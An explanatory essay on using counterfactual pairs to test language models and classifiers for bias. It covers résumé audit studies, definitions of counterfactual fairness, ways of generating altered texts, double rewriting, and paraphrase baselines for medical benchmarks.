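# Counterfactual data as a test for bias in language models, and where it goes wrong

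## Changing one detail and comparing the answers

In a counterfactual test of a language model, researchers change one detail of a text and compare the model's answers to the two versions. They use such tests mostly to look for bias. They change a name, a pronoun, a stated religion or a style of writing, and check whether a hiring recommendation or a diagnosis changes too. The two texts are called a counterfactual pair, and they should differ only in the chosen detail.

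*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example of two loan applications that differ only in one sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, rejected one and approved the other. Its written reasoning never cited religion. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern when it rejected the first application, and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when it approved the second.

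Religion may well have affected the decision, but one pair cannot establish that. Language models usually generate words partly at random, so the same application submitted twice can get two different answers. The extra sentence may also suggest something besides religion, for instance that the applicant has a community to fall back on. The relevant evidence is whether decisions shift in the same direction over many such pairs. A systematic change in a model's output caused by a change in one input detail is called dependence.

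### Résumé audits of human employers

Social scientists tried the method on people long before language models existed. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, cite British studies of this kind going back to 1970. They ran their own experiment because surveys record far less about a worker than an employer sees. Surveys showed that African-Americans earned less than Whites and were twice as likely to be unemployed, but when two workers who look alike in a survey fare differently, the reason could be race or something the employer noticed that the survey didn't record. Some earlier researchers had sent matched pairs of people, one White and one from a minority, to real job interviews. But no two people match in everything, and these applicants knew the purpose of the study, which could affect how they behaved.

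Paper résumés avoid both difficulties. In 2001 and 2002 Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, clerical, administrative and customer service jobs. They answered most advertisements with four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. They gave one of each, chosen at random, a distinctively African-American name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other two a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records, asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each one, and dropped a few, such as Maurice and Jerome, that people did not associate with the expected race.

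Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for those with African-American names. The researchers estimated that a White name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. Because they assigned the names at random, differences in qualifications cannot explain the gap.

The results for each advertisement are also relevant to tests of models. About 88 percent of employers treated the two groups equally, mostly by calling nobody. Another 8.4 percent favored White applicants, and 3.5 percent favored African-American applicants. The evidence of discrimination is the imbalance between those last two figures, which a count of how often the groups were treated differently would not have shown.

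A name is only a proxy for race. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that some employers may not notice the name, and that a distinctive name might also suggest social class. To check for the second problem, they compared callbacks for each name with the education of mothers who chose it, and found little relationship. They had also considered signaling race through membership in a minority group, but decided against it because the affiliation might convey more than race. The sentence about religion in the loan application might likewise convey more than religion.

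A later and much larger audit, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. The average gender gap was insignificant, but the gap varied widely between companies. An average close to zero can therefore hide discrimination at individual companies.

*Computer says 'no'* (Lippens, 2023) applied the design to ChatGPT, which rated invented applicants in 34,560 combinations of a vacancy and a CV. A model is in one respect easier to test than an employer, because a tester can give it the same résumé under two names as many times as they like, provided it keeps no memory between sessions. An employer would notice the duplicate, so audits of employers compare averages across many firms.

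### What correlation leaves open

Random names solved a problem that arises with any record of past decisions. Two things can occur together without one causing the other, because a third thing, called a confounder, causes both. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) gives a small example in text. The task is sentiment analysis, which means deciding whether a review is favorable, and the reviews are short sentences such as "the pizza was amazing".

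Suppose that the reviewers tend to praise pizza and criticize sushi, and let α be the strength of that tendency. In the simplest version, the share of favorable reviews is (1 + α)/2 for pizza and (1 − α)/2 for sushi. At α = 0.5, three quarters of the pizza reviews are favorable and a quarter of the sushi reviews are. The word "pizza" is then a good predictor of praise. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the review as favorable as before, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it less favorable.

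Causal notation distinguishes the two questions. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of an outcome Y among cases where X happens to equal x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when someone sets X to x. In the food reviews, a review that contains "pizza" is more likely to be favorable, but adding "pizza" to a review does not change the probability that it is favorable.

Conversely, a word can change the verdict without being correlated with it. Suppose a set of reviews has equal numbers of "was delicious" and "was not disappointing", which are favorable, and of "was disappointing" and "was not delicious", which are unfavorable. A search for correlations between single words and verdicts would find nothing, yet adding or removing "not" reverses the verdict every time.

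*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine what an intervention would do. This limit applies to an outsider who has only a bank's past loan decisions, but someone who can enter a new application into the bank's model avoids it by setting the input directly. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats changes to the input as interventions, just as it does changes to a model's internal workings.

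The food reviews also illustrate two terms. "Amazing" is a robust feature, a part of the input whose relation to the right answer holds in new settings. The link between "pizza" and praise is a spurious correlation, which holds in one dataset but can fail elsewhere, for example among reviewers who dislike pizza. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) defines the terms this way, by whether the relation stays stable. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) instead defines a spurious association as one due to confounding. The definitions largely agree in practice because, according to Eisenstein, how often people use words together changes from place to place more readily than what the words mean.

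Real reviews contain many such correlations. Kaushik and his co-authors found that simple classifiers trained on film reviews treated "romantic" as a sign of praise and "horror" as a sign of dislike. Eisenstein argues that statistics alone cannot identify the harmful correlations, because almost every word correlates with the verdict to some degree. Someone has to know that a film's genre does not determine whether a review is favorable. A model has counterfactual invariance to an irrelevant detail, such as genre here, if its output does not depend on that detail.

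### Changing a person and changing a text

The best-known attempt to build a definition of fairness on these ideas is that of Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A decision is fair to an individual, on their account, if it would have been the same had that individual belonged to a different demographic group. In symbols, a predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

$$P(\hat{Y}_{a'}(U) = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a}(U) = y \mid x, a)$$

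for every outcome y and every value a′ that the attribute can take. A is the protected attribute, such as race, and X is everything else on record about the person. U stands for background factors that nothing else in the causal model influences. The subscript a′ means "had A been a′". Both sides are about the same person, with the same record x and the same actual attribute a.

To work out the counterfactual, the analyst first estimates the background factors U from the recorded data, then changes A to a′, and finally recalculates everything that A influences, including the prediction.

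Kusner and colleagues illustrate that last step, which is easy to overlook, with an insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of a certain race like red cars too, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge them, even if it never asks about race. One of these drivers might well have bought a car of another color if they had belonged to another race, so the color has to change along with the race.

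*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a 2025 survey, states that a loan decision should be the same if the applicant's race or gender differed, "provided all other attributes remain constant". This describes an edited loan application quite well, but it differs from the requirement of Kusner and colleagues, who hold constant only what race or gender does not cause.

A model can meet either requirement without meeting the other, as the red car example shows. A model that sets prices by color alone gives the same answer when somebody edits the stated race, but it is still counterfactually unfair. Kusner and colleagues also show that a linear model using both race and color can recover how aggressive a driver is, which makes it counterfactually fair. Yet its price will change if somebody edits only the race on the form.

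Researchers settle for editing text mainly because the full definition needs a causal model of society, and the data rarely determine one. Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 definition, points out in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that causal models can fit the same data equally well and still imply different answers about which predictors are fair. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) also raises a conceptual difficulty. Before asking what would have happened if a person had been of another race, one has to choose what else would be different in that imagined world, for example whether the person would have had the same parents or grown up in the same town.

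Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, avoid these questions by changing only words. They substitute one identity term for another, such as "straight" for "gay", and require that the model's scores for the two texts, f(x) and f(x′), satisfy |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε, where ε is a small tolerance. They say explicitly that they manipulate the content of a text, not anyone's identity. This makes the test practical, but it can show only how a model responds to a mention of a group, not how the model would have treated a person whose whole life had gone differently.

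### Dependence and unfairness

Accurately measuring how much a model's answers depend on a detail does not settle whether that dependence is wrong. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" in a purely descriptive sense, for a systematic shift in decisions caused by something in the input. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, use it for unequal treatment or outcomes between social groups that arise from historical and structural inequalities of power. They also object that much research assumes a model's output should never vary with a social group, without stating the values behind that assumption.

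"Dependence" is a better word for the descriptive sense because it doesn't assume that the model is being unfair. A doctor told that a patient with abdominal pain is a woman should consider causes that don't arise in men, and so should a model. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) note in *Compared to What?* that relying on demographic details is sometimes appropriate, and their statistical tests measure only how sensitive a model is to those details. Conversely, the insurer that prices by car color shows no dependence on stated race but still treats people unfairly.

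### Two kinds of edit and two uses

An attribute swap changes a person's stated or implied group and should leave the right answer unchanged, as with the new names on the résumés. A label-flipping edit makes a small change that does alter the right answer. Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to turn unfavorable film reviews into favorable ones, and vice versa, without unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in the phrase "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

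A model's answer should stay the same after an attribute swap and change after a label-flipping edit. A model that fails either test is suspect.

Either kind can test a finished model or train a new one. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) adds attribute-swapped copies to the training data with their original labels, to teach the model to ignore the attribute. The similarly named counterfactually augmented data (CAD) contains label-flipping edits with their new labels, which should teach the model to rely on the words that determine the label.

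| | Attribute swap | Label-flipping edit |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Emily becomes Lakisha | "worst" becomes "wildest" |
| Right answer | Stays the same | Changes |
| Sign of trouble in a test | The model's answer changes | The model's answer stays the same |
| Name of the training data | CDA | CAD |

A badly made pair used in a test produces a wrong figure about a model, which a better test can correct. Using the same pair in training teaches the model something false, which affects whoever uses the model afterwards.

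Several problems are common. An edit may change more than intended, a test may leave out context that matters in real use, and a model may treat a key word as if it were the thing the word usually signals, for example by classifying any mention of a minority as hostile. Joshi and He found that training on edited examples can also keep a model from learning robust features that nobody edited, and can strengthen existing spurious correlations.

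## How the altered texts are made

The methods for making a counterfactual pair differ mainly in how much of the text they can change. A fill-in template changes only a word or two, while a language model told to rewrite a text can change any of it. More freedom usually gives more natural text but makes it harder to know what changed besides the intended detail.

### Templates and word lists

A template is a sentence with slots. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) cites one that begins "I am a" and has slots for an adjective and a group. It might produce "I am a kind Muslim" and "I am a kind Christian". The tester controls the wording and knows that both sentences should get the same answer.

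People rarely write sentences like those in templates, so results on templates may not carry over to real text. Garg and colleagues studied toxicity classifiers, which estimate whether readers would find a comment rude or disrespectful. They measured the average difference in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, between a comment and its swapped versions. Training on attribute-swapped copies reduced the difference slightly on real harmless comments, from 0.140 to 0.127, but increased it on harmless template sentences, from 0.180 to 0.226.

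The simplest way to alter real text is to have a program swap paired words from a list, such as "he" and "she". Garg and colleagues used 50 identity terms. They measured the effect only on comments of at most ten tokens (words or pieces of words), because swaps are more likely to make sense in short texts.

In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) used a program with word lists to alter ordinary sentences from news, Wikipedia and other web pages. One person checked samples of 100 sentences and found that the program had handled 40 percent correctly for gender, 23 percent for age and 6 percent for religion. It changed "a catholic school in clintonville" to "a muni school" ("muni" is a Hindu word for a sage) and "spoiling our children" to "spoiling our midlevels".

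Gender is easier to swap than age or religion because English sentences often mention it in passing. "The engineer said she would review the code" works just as well with "he". Writers seldom mention age or religion unless it matters to the subject, so the rest of the sentence tends to depend on it. "Christians go to church", an example from Garg and colleagues, needs two changes to become "Jews go to temple".

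To swap gendered words, a program has to work out the grammar first, because "her" becomes "his" in "her code" but "him" in "the editor thanked her". It may also change one word and miss another that should change with it. Görge and colleagues discuss a sentence about a woman who may have wanted "a celebrity boyfriend". Replacing only "boyfriend" with "girlfriend" changes her apparent sexual orientation instead of her gender. Words with several meanings also cause errors. For example, a list that pairs "straight" with "gay" will alter "go straight home".

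Görge and colleagues improved on the plain list by having a language model choose most of the replacements and check the results. They also skipped any sentence that contained a year or a word such as "president" or "war", since a swap could falsify history. The share of correct decisions rose to 77 percent for gender, 78 percent for age and 46 percent for religion. But leaving a sentence unchanged can count as a correct decision, and the new program left most sentences unchanged. For age, it altered 2 percent of the relevant sentences, compared with 34 percent before. The checks were also imperfect. The instructions for checking edits listed the "girlfriend" edit as valid, and the instructions for choosing words recommended "The Jewish monk meditated daily" as a replacement for a sentence about a Buddhist monk.

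### Names and human editors

A name swap changes even less of the text. Replacing Emily Walsh with Lakisha Washington at the top of a résumé leaves every qualification the same and the grammar correct. But if Emily becomes Jamal, any "she" in a reference letter has to change too. Names can also suggest class, and they don't reliably identify gender or religion. Görge and colleagues kept them off their lists because "Jordan" could be a man or a woman, and someone called "Markus" need not be Christian, despite the name's Christian associations.

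Human editors can fix pronouns, notice double meanings and find wording that isn't on any word list. One crowd worker reversed the verdict of a film review by changing "worst" to "wildest", which still suited the sentence. Fryer and colleagues point out that such work is slow and expensive, which limits how many pairs a tester can produce.

### Swaps that change the right answer

Even a fluent, consistent swap can produce a pair that should not get equal answers. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". People online often use "gay" as an insult but not "straight", so a good toxicity classifier should score the first sentence higher. A test that counts every difference as bias would penalize the classifier for a correct score, and training it to ignore the difference could leave the more vulnerable group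 less protected.

Garg and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, relying mainly on harmless comments. These usually stay harmless when one group is swapped for another, whereas a comment that is toxic only because it attacks one group becomes harmless with almost any other, so its correct label changes. Fryer and colleagues left out toxic comments, since many were toxic only because of a slur. Harmless comments can still cause problems, as one that mentions "black power" may become toxic when the phrase changes to "white power".

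Asymmetric pairs had a substantial effect on training. Garg and colleagues trained one classifier with a heavy penalty for scoring the two versions of a comment differently. Among toxic comments with identity terms, it misjudged 83 that the original classifier had judged correctly. One of the researchers labeled these by hand and found that 27 of them had asymmetric counterparts. The new classifier also corrected 20 of the original's mistakes, none of which involved an asymmetric pair.

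Applying the penalty only to harmless comments did not solve the problem, because the classifier still learned to treat the identity words as nearly interchangeable wherever they appeared. The average difference in score on toxic comments fell from 0.241 to 0.029. A tester can leave asymmetric pairs out of a test, but leaving them out of training did not stop the classifier from giving both texts in such a pair nearly the same score.

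### Rewriting by a language model

Fryer and colleagues wanted pairs as varied as human edits, with no more work than using a word list. They used LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. They gave it a few example rewrites, an online comment and an instruction such as "make this not about Muslims", and it produced up to 16 attempts. A program discarded attempts that strayed too far from the original in wording or meaning, or that still seemed to refer to the group. People then judged the best of those that remained.

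The model found replacements that nobody would put on a list of word swaps. For example, it changed "Some people are born transgender" to "Some people are born left-handed" and kept the rest of the comment, which asks why this is a political question. A list would have supplied "cisgender", which still brings transgender people to mind because writers seldom use the word except when discussing them.

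Fryer and colleagues compared four rewriting methods on 200 harmless comments about Islam. Three of the researchers rated the rewrites without knowing which method had produced each one. A good rewrite had to be fluent, contain no reference to Islam, deserve the same toxicity label and keep roughly the same meaning. One of the original comments complained that an article never mentioned "islam", "islamic" or "Muslim".

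| Method | What replaced the three words | Share of rewrites rated good |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting listed words | Three empty pairs of quotation marks | 33.0% |
| Swapping listed words | "christianity", "christian", "christian" | 84.5% |
| Polyjuice, a smaller model trained to write variations | "islam", "islamic", "islandic" | 10.5% |
| LaMDA | "christian", "christians", "Christ" | 62.3% |

The word list performed best, partly because most terms for Islam have a ready Christian counterpart. It did about as well as LaMDA on comments about Judaism, sexual orientation and transgender people, though the researchers tried it on only 20 comments for each topic. LaMDA's most common error was leaving in some reference to the group. The automatic ranking caused some of the failures, since about half of the failed comments had a usable rewrite lower in the ranking.

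The choice of method also affected the measured bias. Fryer and colleagues ran the good pairs through Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. Removing the reference to Islam lowered the average score by 0.08 with the word list, 0.15 with LaMDA and 0.17 with deletion. They suspect that the classifier treats any mention of religion as a sign of toxicity. If so, replacing Islam with Christianity hides part of the effect. A tester has to decide whether to compare a comment about Muslims with one about Christians, as the word list does, or with one that mentions no religion, as deletion does.

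By 2026, general-purpose models commonly did most of the work of making altered texts. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to insert the attributes, check the quality of the texts and score some of the answers for bias, while experts audited a sample. The instructions given to models have also become stricter. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) requires the model to change one concept, keep everything else, add no new facts about anyone, and then comment on whether the result is coherent.

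Models still make mistakes when altering texts. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of medical questions, asked models for the smallest realistic change that would lead to a different answer. One good edit doubled a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which doubled the correct dose of heparin, a blood thinner. Another edit, which was faulty, read "The patient has a 24-year-old woman instead of a man". The study classed it as invalid because the answer stayed the same. That criterion is sensible for label-flipping edits but would be wrong for attribute swaps.

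### Off-target changes and rewriting twice

Garbled sentences are easy to spot, but a fluent rewrite can hide an off-target change, meaning a change to anything other than the intended detail. Fryer and colleagues introduce their method with an example in which LaMDA rewrote a comment about headscarves to be about yarmulkes. The new version reads naturally, but it also changes "Muslim woman" to "Jewish man", so the two comments differ in gender as well as religion.

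Résumés are especially vulnerable to unintended changes. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) warns that a model that writes both a résumé and its demographic variant may also change how qualified the applicant seems. It recommends using a model from a different family to score the résumés, in case models favor their own writing. This is reasonable, but it doesn't help when the variant actually describes a weaker candidate. Many testers therefore have another model inspect the pairs. After such a check, Arcuschin and colleagues dropped 42 percent of the concepts they wanted to test.

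Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, accept that rewrites will be imperfect and try to cancel out the errors. They study reward models, which score other models' answers to guide their training. They noticed that GPT-4o, which they used for rewriting, almost always corrects spelling mistakes, even when told to change only the chosen attribute. Comparing a misspelled original with its corrected rewrite therefore measures the effect of spelling as well as that of the attribute.

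Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time, back to its original state, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. Let y be a text that has the attribute, Re(y, 0) a rewrite without it, and R the reward. The estimated effect of the attribute on that text is

$$\delta = R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y,0))$$

For a text without the attribute, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it. The final estimate is an average over many texts.

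Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews, using an attribute that should not matter, whether the review starts with a vowel. They misspelled some words, but only in reviews that started with a vowel. Two of the reviews received these rewards:

| | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review with misspellings | Vowel, −7.6 | Consonant, −5.6 | Vowel, −5.6 |
| Review without misspellings | Consonant, −5.2 | Vowel, −5.2 | Consonant, −5.1 |

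The first review originally began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". Comparing the original with its rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if starting with a vowel lowered the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites, both spelled correctly, gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. For the second review, the figures are 0 and −0.1. The average estimated effect across the two reviews is therefore −1.0 with a single rewrite and −0.05 with a double one, and the true effect is presumably zero.

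The second review also shows how a rewriter's changes persist. It began "My girlfriend", which became "An ex-girlfriend" in the first rewrite and then "My ex-girlfriend" in the second. Because the relationship is over in both rewrites, the breakup cannot explain a difference between them.

As Reber and colleagues introduced more misspellings, the error from rewriting once grew, while the error from rewriting twice stayed near zero. Rewriting twice was also cheap, costing them about $60 for 25,000 reviews.

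The method provably gives the right answer on average if off-target changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if those changes shift the reward by the same amount whether or not the text has the attribute.

The first assumption is doubtful for many tests of social bias. Suppose a rewriter makes an applicant sound more modest when it turns a man into a woman, and more confident when it turns a woman into a man. The second rewrite reverses the first, so the two versions still differ in modesty. Rewriting twice removes the effect of changes that a model makes in both directions, such as correcting spelling, but not of stereotypes that it applies to one group.

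The same problem can affect other attributes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to study what reward models and other automated judges prefer. The models chose the longer of two answers 60.1 percent of the time, and an answer with list formatting 89.5 percent of the time. But in the paper's sample pair for length, the short answer only names benefits of exercise, while the long one also specifies "at least 30 minutes daily" and mentions the hormone cortisol. If lengthening adds facts and shortening removes them, some of the apparent preference for length may be a preference for information.

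Some texts also lack the attribute. Reber and colleagues asked their rewriter to make a neutral question about folding clothes sound negative, and it produced "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square". They looked for such cases by reading the results, and acknowledge that judging the quality of a rewrite is subjective.

### Pairs that contradict themselves

An edit may also change too little. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied an earlier method to records of breast cancer patients. The method has a model list the concepts in a text, then changes them one at a time. One patient was in her sixties and had gone through menopause at 40 or later. The method changed her age to between 30 and 39 and left the rest alone, so the edited record described a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. In another record, the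 method changed an employee's job from entry-level to executive but left the salary at under $3,000 a month.

A model's answer to an impossible case reveals little about how it handles real ones, because it may respond to the contradiction or treat one of the facts as a mistake. The executive is a less clear case, because such a salary is unusual but not impossible. Mayne and colleagues object that the combination does not occur in the data.

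Better editors would not necessarily help, because the hard part is deciding what else should change. *LIBERTy* (2026) argues that people and language models both make the smallest edit that seems to do the job. Models therefore score well when researchers compare their edits with human ones, but this shows only that they edit as people do. Their edits scored worse against counterfactuals calculated from the causal process behind the data. That calculation resembles the last step in Kusner and colleagues' definition, where everything the attribute influences has to change with it.

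Mayne and colleagues propose finding pairs in a table of real records instead of writing them. They group numbers such as ages into ranges and look for records that differ from the original in at most two features. A template then turns each record into a short description. Because the records are real, every combination of features has occurred at least once, and related features such as age and menopause can change together.

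The method is meant to test whether a model's explanations help an observer predict its other answers. Pairs of records that differ in two features suit that purpose well, but they are less suitable for measuring dependence on a single attribute. If a model changes its prediction for a younger patient who has not reached menopause, the tester cannot tell whether age or menopausal status caused the change. Requiring records to differ in only one feature would solve this problem, but it would also rule out most of the pairs in which a realistic change of age brings other changes with it.

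## Telling a real dependence from sensitivity to wording

A model's answers to the two texts in a counterfactual pair can differ because of the changed attribute, because of incidental differences in wording, or by chance. Only some ways of measuring the difference help to separate these causes.

### Measuring a change in the answer

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the model's answer differs between the two versions. It counts every change equally, whichever version got the more favorable answer.

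The signed difference in acceptance is the acceptance rate for one version minus the rate for the other, so its sign shows which version was accepted more often. In the loan test with the sentence about religion, Arcuschin and colleagues found that, over 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from the majority religion.

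Both measures use only the final answer, so they can miss a change in the model's confidence. With some models, a tester can read the probability of each possible answer. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, "yes" is still the more likely answer, but the model is less sure. Researchers often express such changes in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), where log is the natural logarithm, and they equal 0 when p is 0.50. The fall from 0.95 to 0.85 lowers the log-odds from 2.94 to 1.73, a shift of −1.21. A shift of +1 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises 0.95 only to 0.98.

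Jensen-Shannon divergence also uses the probabilities but ignores direction. If P and Q are the model's probabilities for the two versions, and M is the average of P and Q, it equals

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}$$

where k runs over the possible answers. The result is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. A fall from 0.95 to 0.85 gives about 0.02, and so does a rise from 0.85 to 0.95. The measure suits questions with several possible answers, where a change may have no obvious direction.

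McNemar's test checks whether flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other by more than chance would likely produce. It ignores pairs in which both versions received the same answer. If b pairs flip one way and c pairs flip the other, the statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c). Without a systematic effect, flips should go either way equally often, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time.

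### A worked example

Suppose a model screens 1,000 résumés, each under a woman's name and a man's name. It accepts 40 of them only under the woman's name and 20 only under the man's. The flip rate is 6 percent (60 of 1,000), and the acceptance rate is 2 percentage points higher under women's names. McNemar's statistic is (40 − 20)² / 60 = 6.67, and chance would produce a value at least that large in about one test in a hundred.

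Suppose the tester also rewords each résumé without changing the name or the meaning, and the model changes its answer in 6 percent of those cases too, with half of the changes in each direction.

| | Changing the name | Rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Flips in one direction | 40 | 30 |
| Flips in the other direction | 20 | 30 |
| Flip rate | 6% | 6% |
| Difference in acceptance | 2 points | 0 points |
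| McNemar's statistic | 6.67 | 0 |

The flip rate is no higher for a change of name than for a change of wording, but the change of name favors women, while rewording helps as many applicants as it hurts. The two measures based on probabilities could differ in the same way. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence might be equal for both changes even though the average shift in log-odds is zero for rewording and positive for women's names.

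The 2-point difference would be in doubt if rewording the résumés also moved acceptance by about 2 points, for example because the new versions sounded more polished. An incidental feature of the wording could then explain an effect of that size.

If changing the name instead produced 60 flips each way, the acceptance rates would be equal, but the flip rate would be 12 percent, twice that for rewording. The model would then depend on the name without favoring either gender overall, perhaps because it accepts women more often for some jobs and men more often for others.

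### Comparing a swap with a paraphrase

Yang and colleagues argue that researchers have often skipped this comparison. They consider every counterfactual edit a compound treatment, a term from causal inference for an intervention that combines several changes. A tester can change a patient's gender in a text only by changing words, such as pronouns, a label like "male" or a first name. Each option also alters incidental features, such as how common the words are. If a model reacts differently to each option, "the effect of gender" has no single value.

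Remedies from causal inference include specifying the intervention more narrowly, trying many versions of it to see whether the effect is stable, and estimating an average effect across versions. Yang and colleagues adapt the last of these by testing whether an attribute swap changes the model's output more than a harmless edit of the same size does. The change caused by the harmless edit is the paraphrase baseline.

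Models react more to larger edits. When Yang and colleagues reworded medical cases for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, its answer on whether the patient could manage at home flipped 6 percent of the time when 5 percent of the tokens changed and 14 percent of the time when 60 percent changed. They therefore had GPT-5.2 write paraphrases that changed about as many tokens as the swap did. In one post about arm pain after sneezing, swapping the patient's gender changed one token out of 58, so the paraphrase also changed one, from "somewhat" to "fairly". GPT-5.2 had up to 50 attempts to match the swap's share of changed tokens to within half a percentage point. If it failed, they generally used the closest attempt that changed fewer tokens than the swap.

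Their best-known result comes from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of medical exams. They kept 919 questions about diagnosis in which gender should not matter, and tested two models derived from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The 8-billion-parameter model changed its answer to 14.9 percent of the questions after a gender swap and 14.1 percent after a paraphrase, a gap of about seven questions that could easily be chance. The 70-billion-parameter model changed 7.4 percent of its answers after a gender swap and 6.0 percent after a paraphrase, a small but statistically significant difference.

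Flip rates this high are a problem whatever their cause, because a diagnosis should not depend on how a sentence is worded. But a tester who saw only the 14.9 percent flip rate would probably have blamed gender, even though the paraphrase results give little reason to blame it.

Yang and colleagues checked that their method can detect a real effect. They swapped the patient's gender and asked two sizes of Llama 3.1, "Is this patient male?" The 8B model changed its answer in 87 percent of cases and the 70B model in 96 percent. These rates were 84 and 96 percentage points higher than the rates for paraphrases. As a negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient one year older. On the 8B model, four of their five measures found no significant effect, and the fifth was barely significant (p = 0.046).

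The positive control is an easy test because the question asks directly about what changed. A method that detects a change in 87 percent of answers might still miss a bias that affects 2 percent of them.

### What happened to earlier findings

Yang and colleagues applied the method to several published tests. In one of these, *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) edited patient descriptions by swapping or removing gender, or by making the patient sound more uncertain or more expressive. Four models and 36 medical students judged whether each patient could manage at home, should come in, and needed resources such as a lab test. The researchers concluded that models were more sensitive than people to gender and style.

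That conclusion rests on mutual information, a measure of how well the answer to one version of a case predicts the answer to the other. Gourabathina and colleagues read a high value as a sign of stable decisions. But a model that recommends a lab test in both versions of every case has a mutual information of zero, even though it never changes its answer. The models did give nearly uniform answers. In the replication by Yang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B recommended extra resources in 99 of the 100 original cases. The students gave more varied answers, so part of their higher score may reflect variety instead of stability.

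Yang and colleagues tested the four edits on both sizes of Llama 3.1, using the three questions and five measures: the flip rate, mutual information, a correlation between the two answers, Jensen-Shannon divergence and a closely related measure. Of the resulting 120 tests against paraphrases, 5 were significant after correction for the number of tests, all for the expressive style on the smaller model. The gender edits had no significant effect, even compared with adding the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment."

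The baseline was less exact for style than for gender. Rewriting a case in an uncertain or expressive style often changed more than half of its tokens, and GPT-5.2 could not always write a paraphrase that different. It matched only 43 of the 196 edits that changed more than 20 percent of the tokens. For the rest, its paraphrases changed too few tokens, which makes the lack of an effect for the uncertain style more convincing and the effect for the expressive style less convincing.

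The reanalysis weakens the claim that gender in particular affects the models' advice. It has no human baseline, so it does not test whether models are less consistent than medical students.

In another test, *Q-Pain*, Logé, Ross and colleagues (2021) wrote descriptions of patients in pain with blanks for race and gender, and asked a model whether to prescribe pain medication. GPT-2 Large, an early and small language model, was most likely to refuse it to Asian men. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment and found significant differences in 5 of 28 comparisons between groups. For example, the probability of refusal was 2.9 percentage points higher for Asian men than for Hispanic men. But in 4 of those 5 comparisons, a paraphrase that changed the text by the same amount also changed the probability of refusal significantly.

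These tests took direction into account, so they show that rewording can push a model's answers consistently one way. But a model can respond to both race and wording, so the tests leave open whether rewording explains the racial differences. Yang and colleagues also compared the two effects directly. Once they used paraphrases as the baseline, they did not find that GPT-2 Large refused Black or Asian male patients significantly more often than White male patients, and the same was true of two newer models. They also cite *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support* (Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti, 2024) as finding no significant overall bias in eight more recent models on the same cases.

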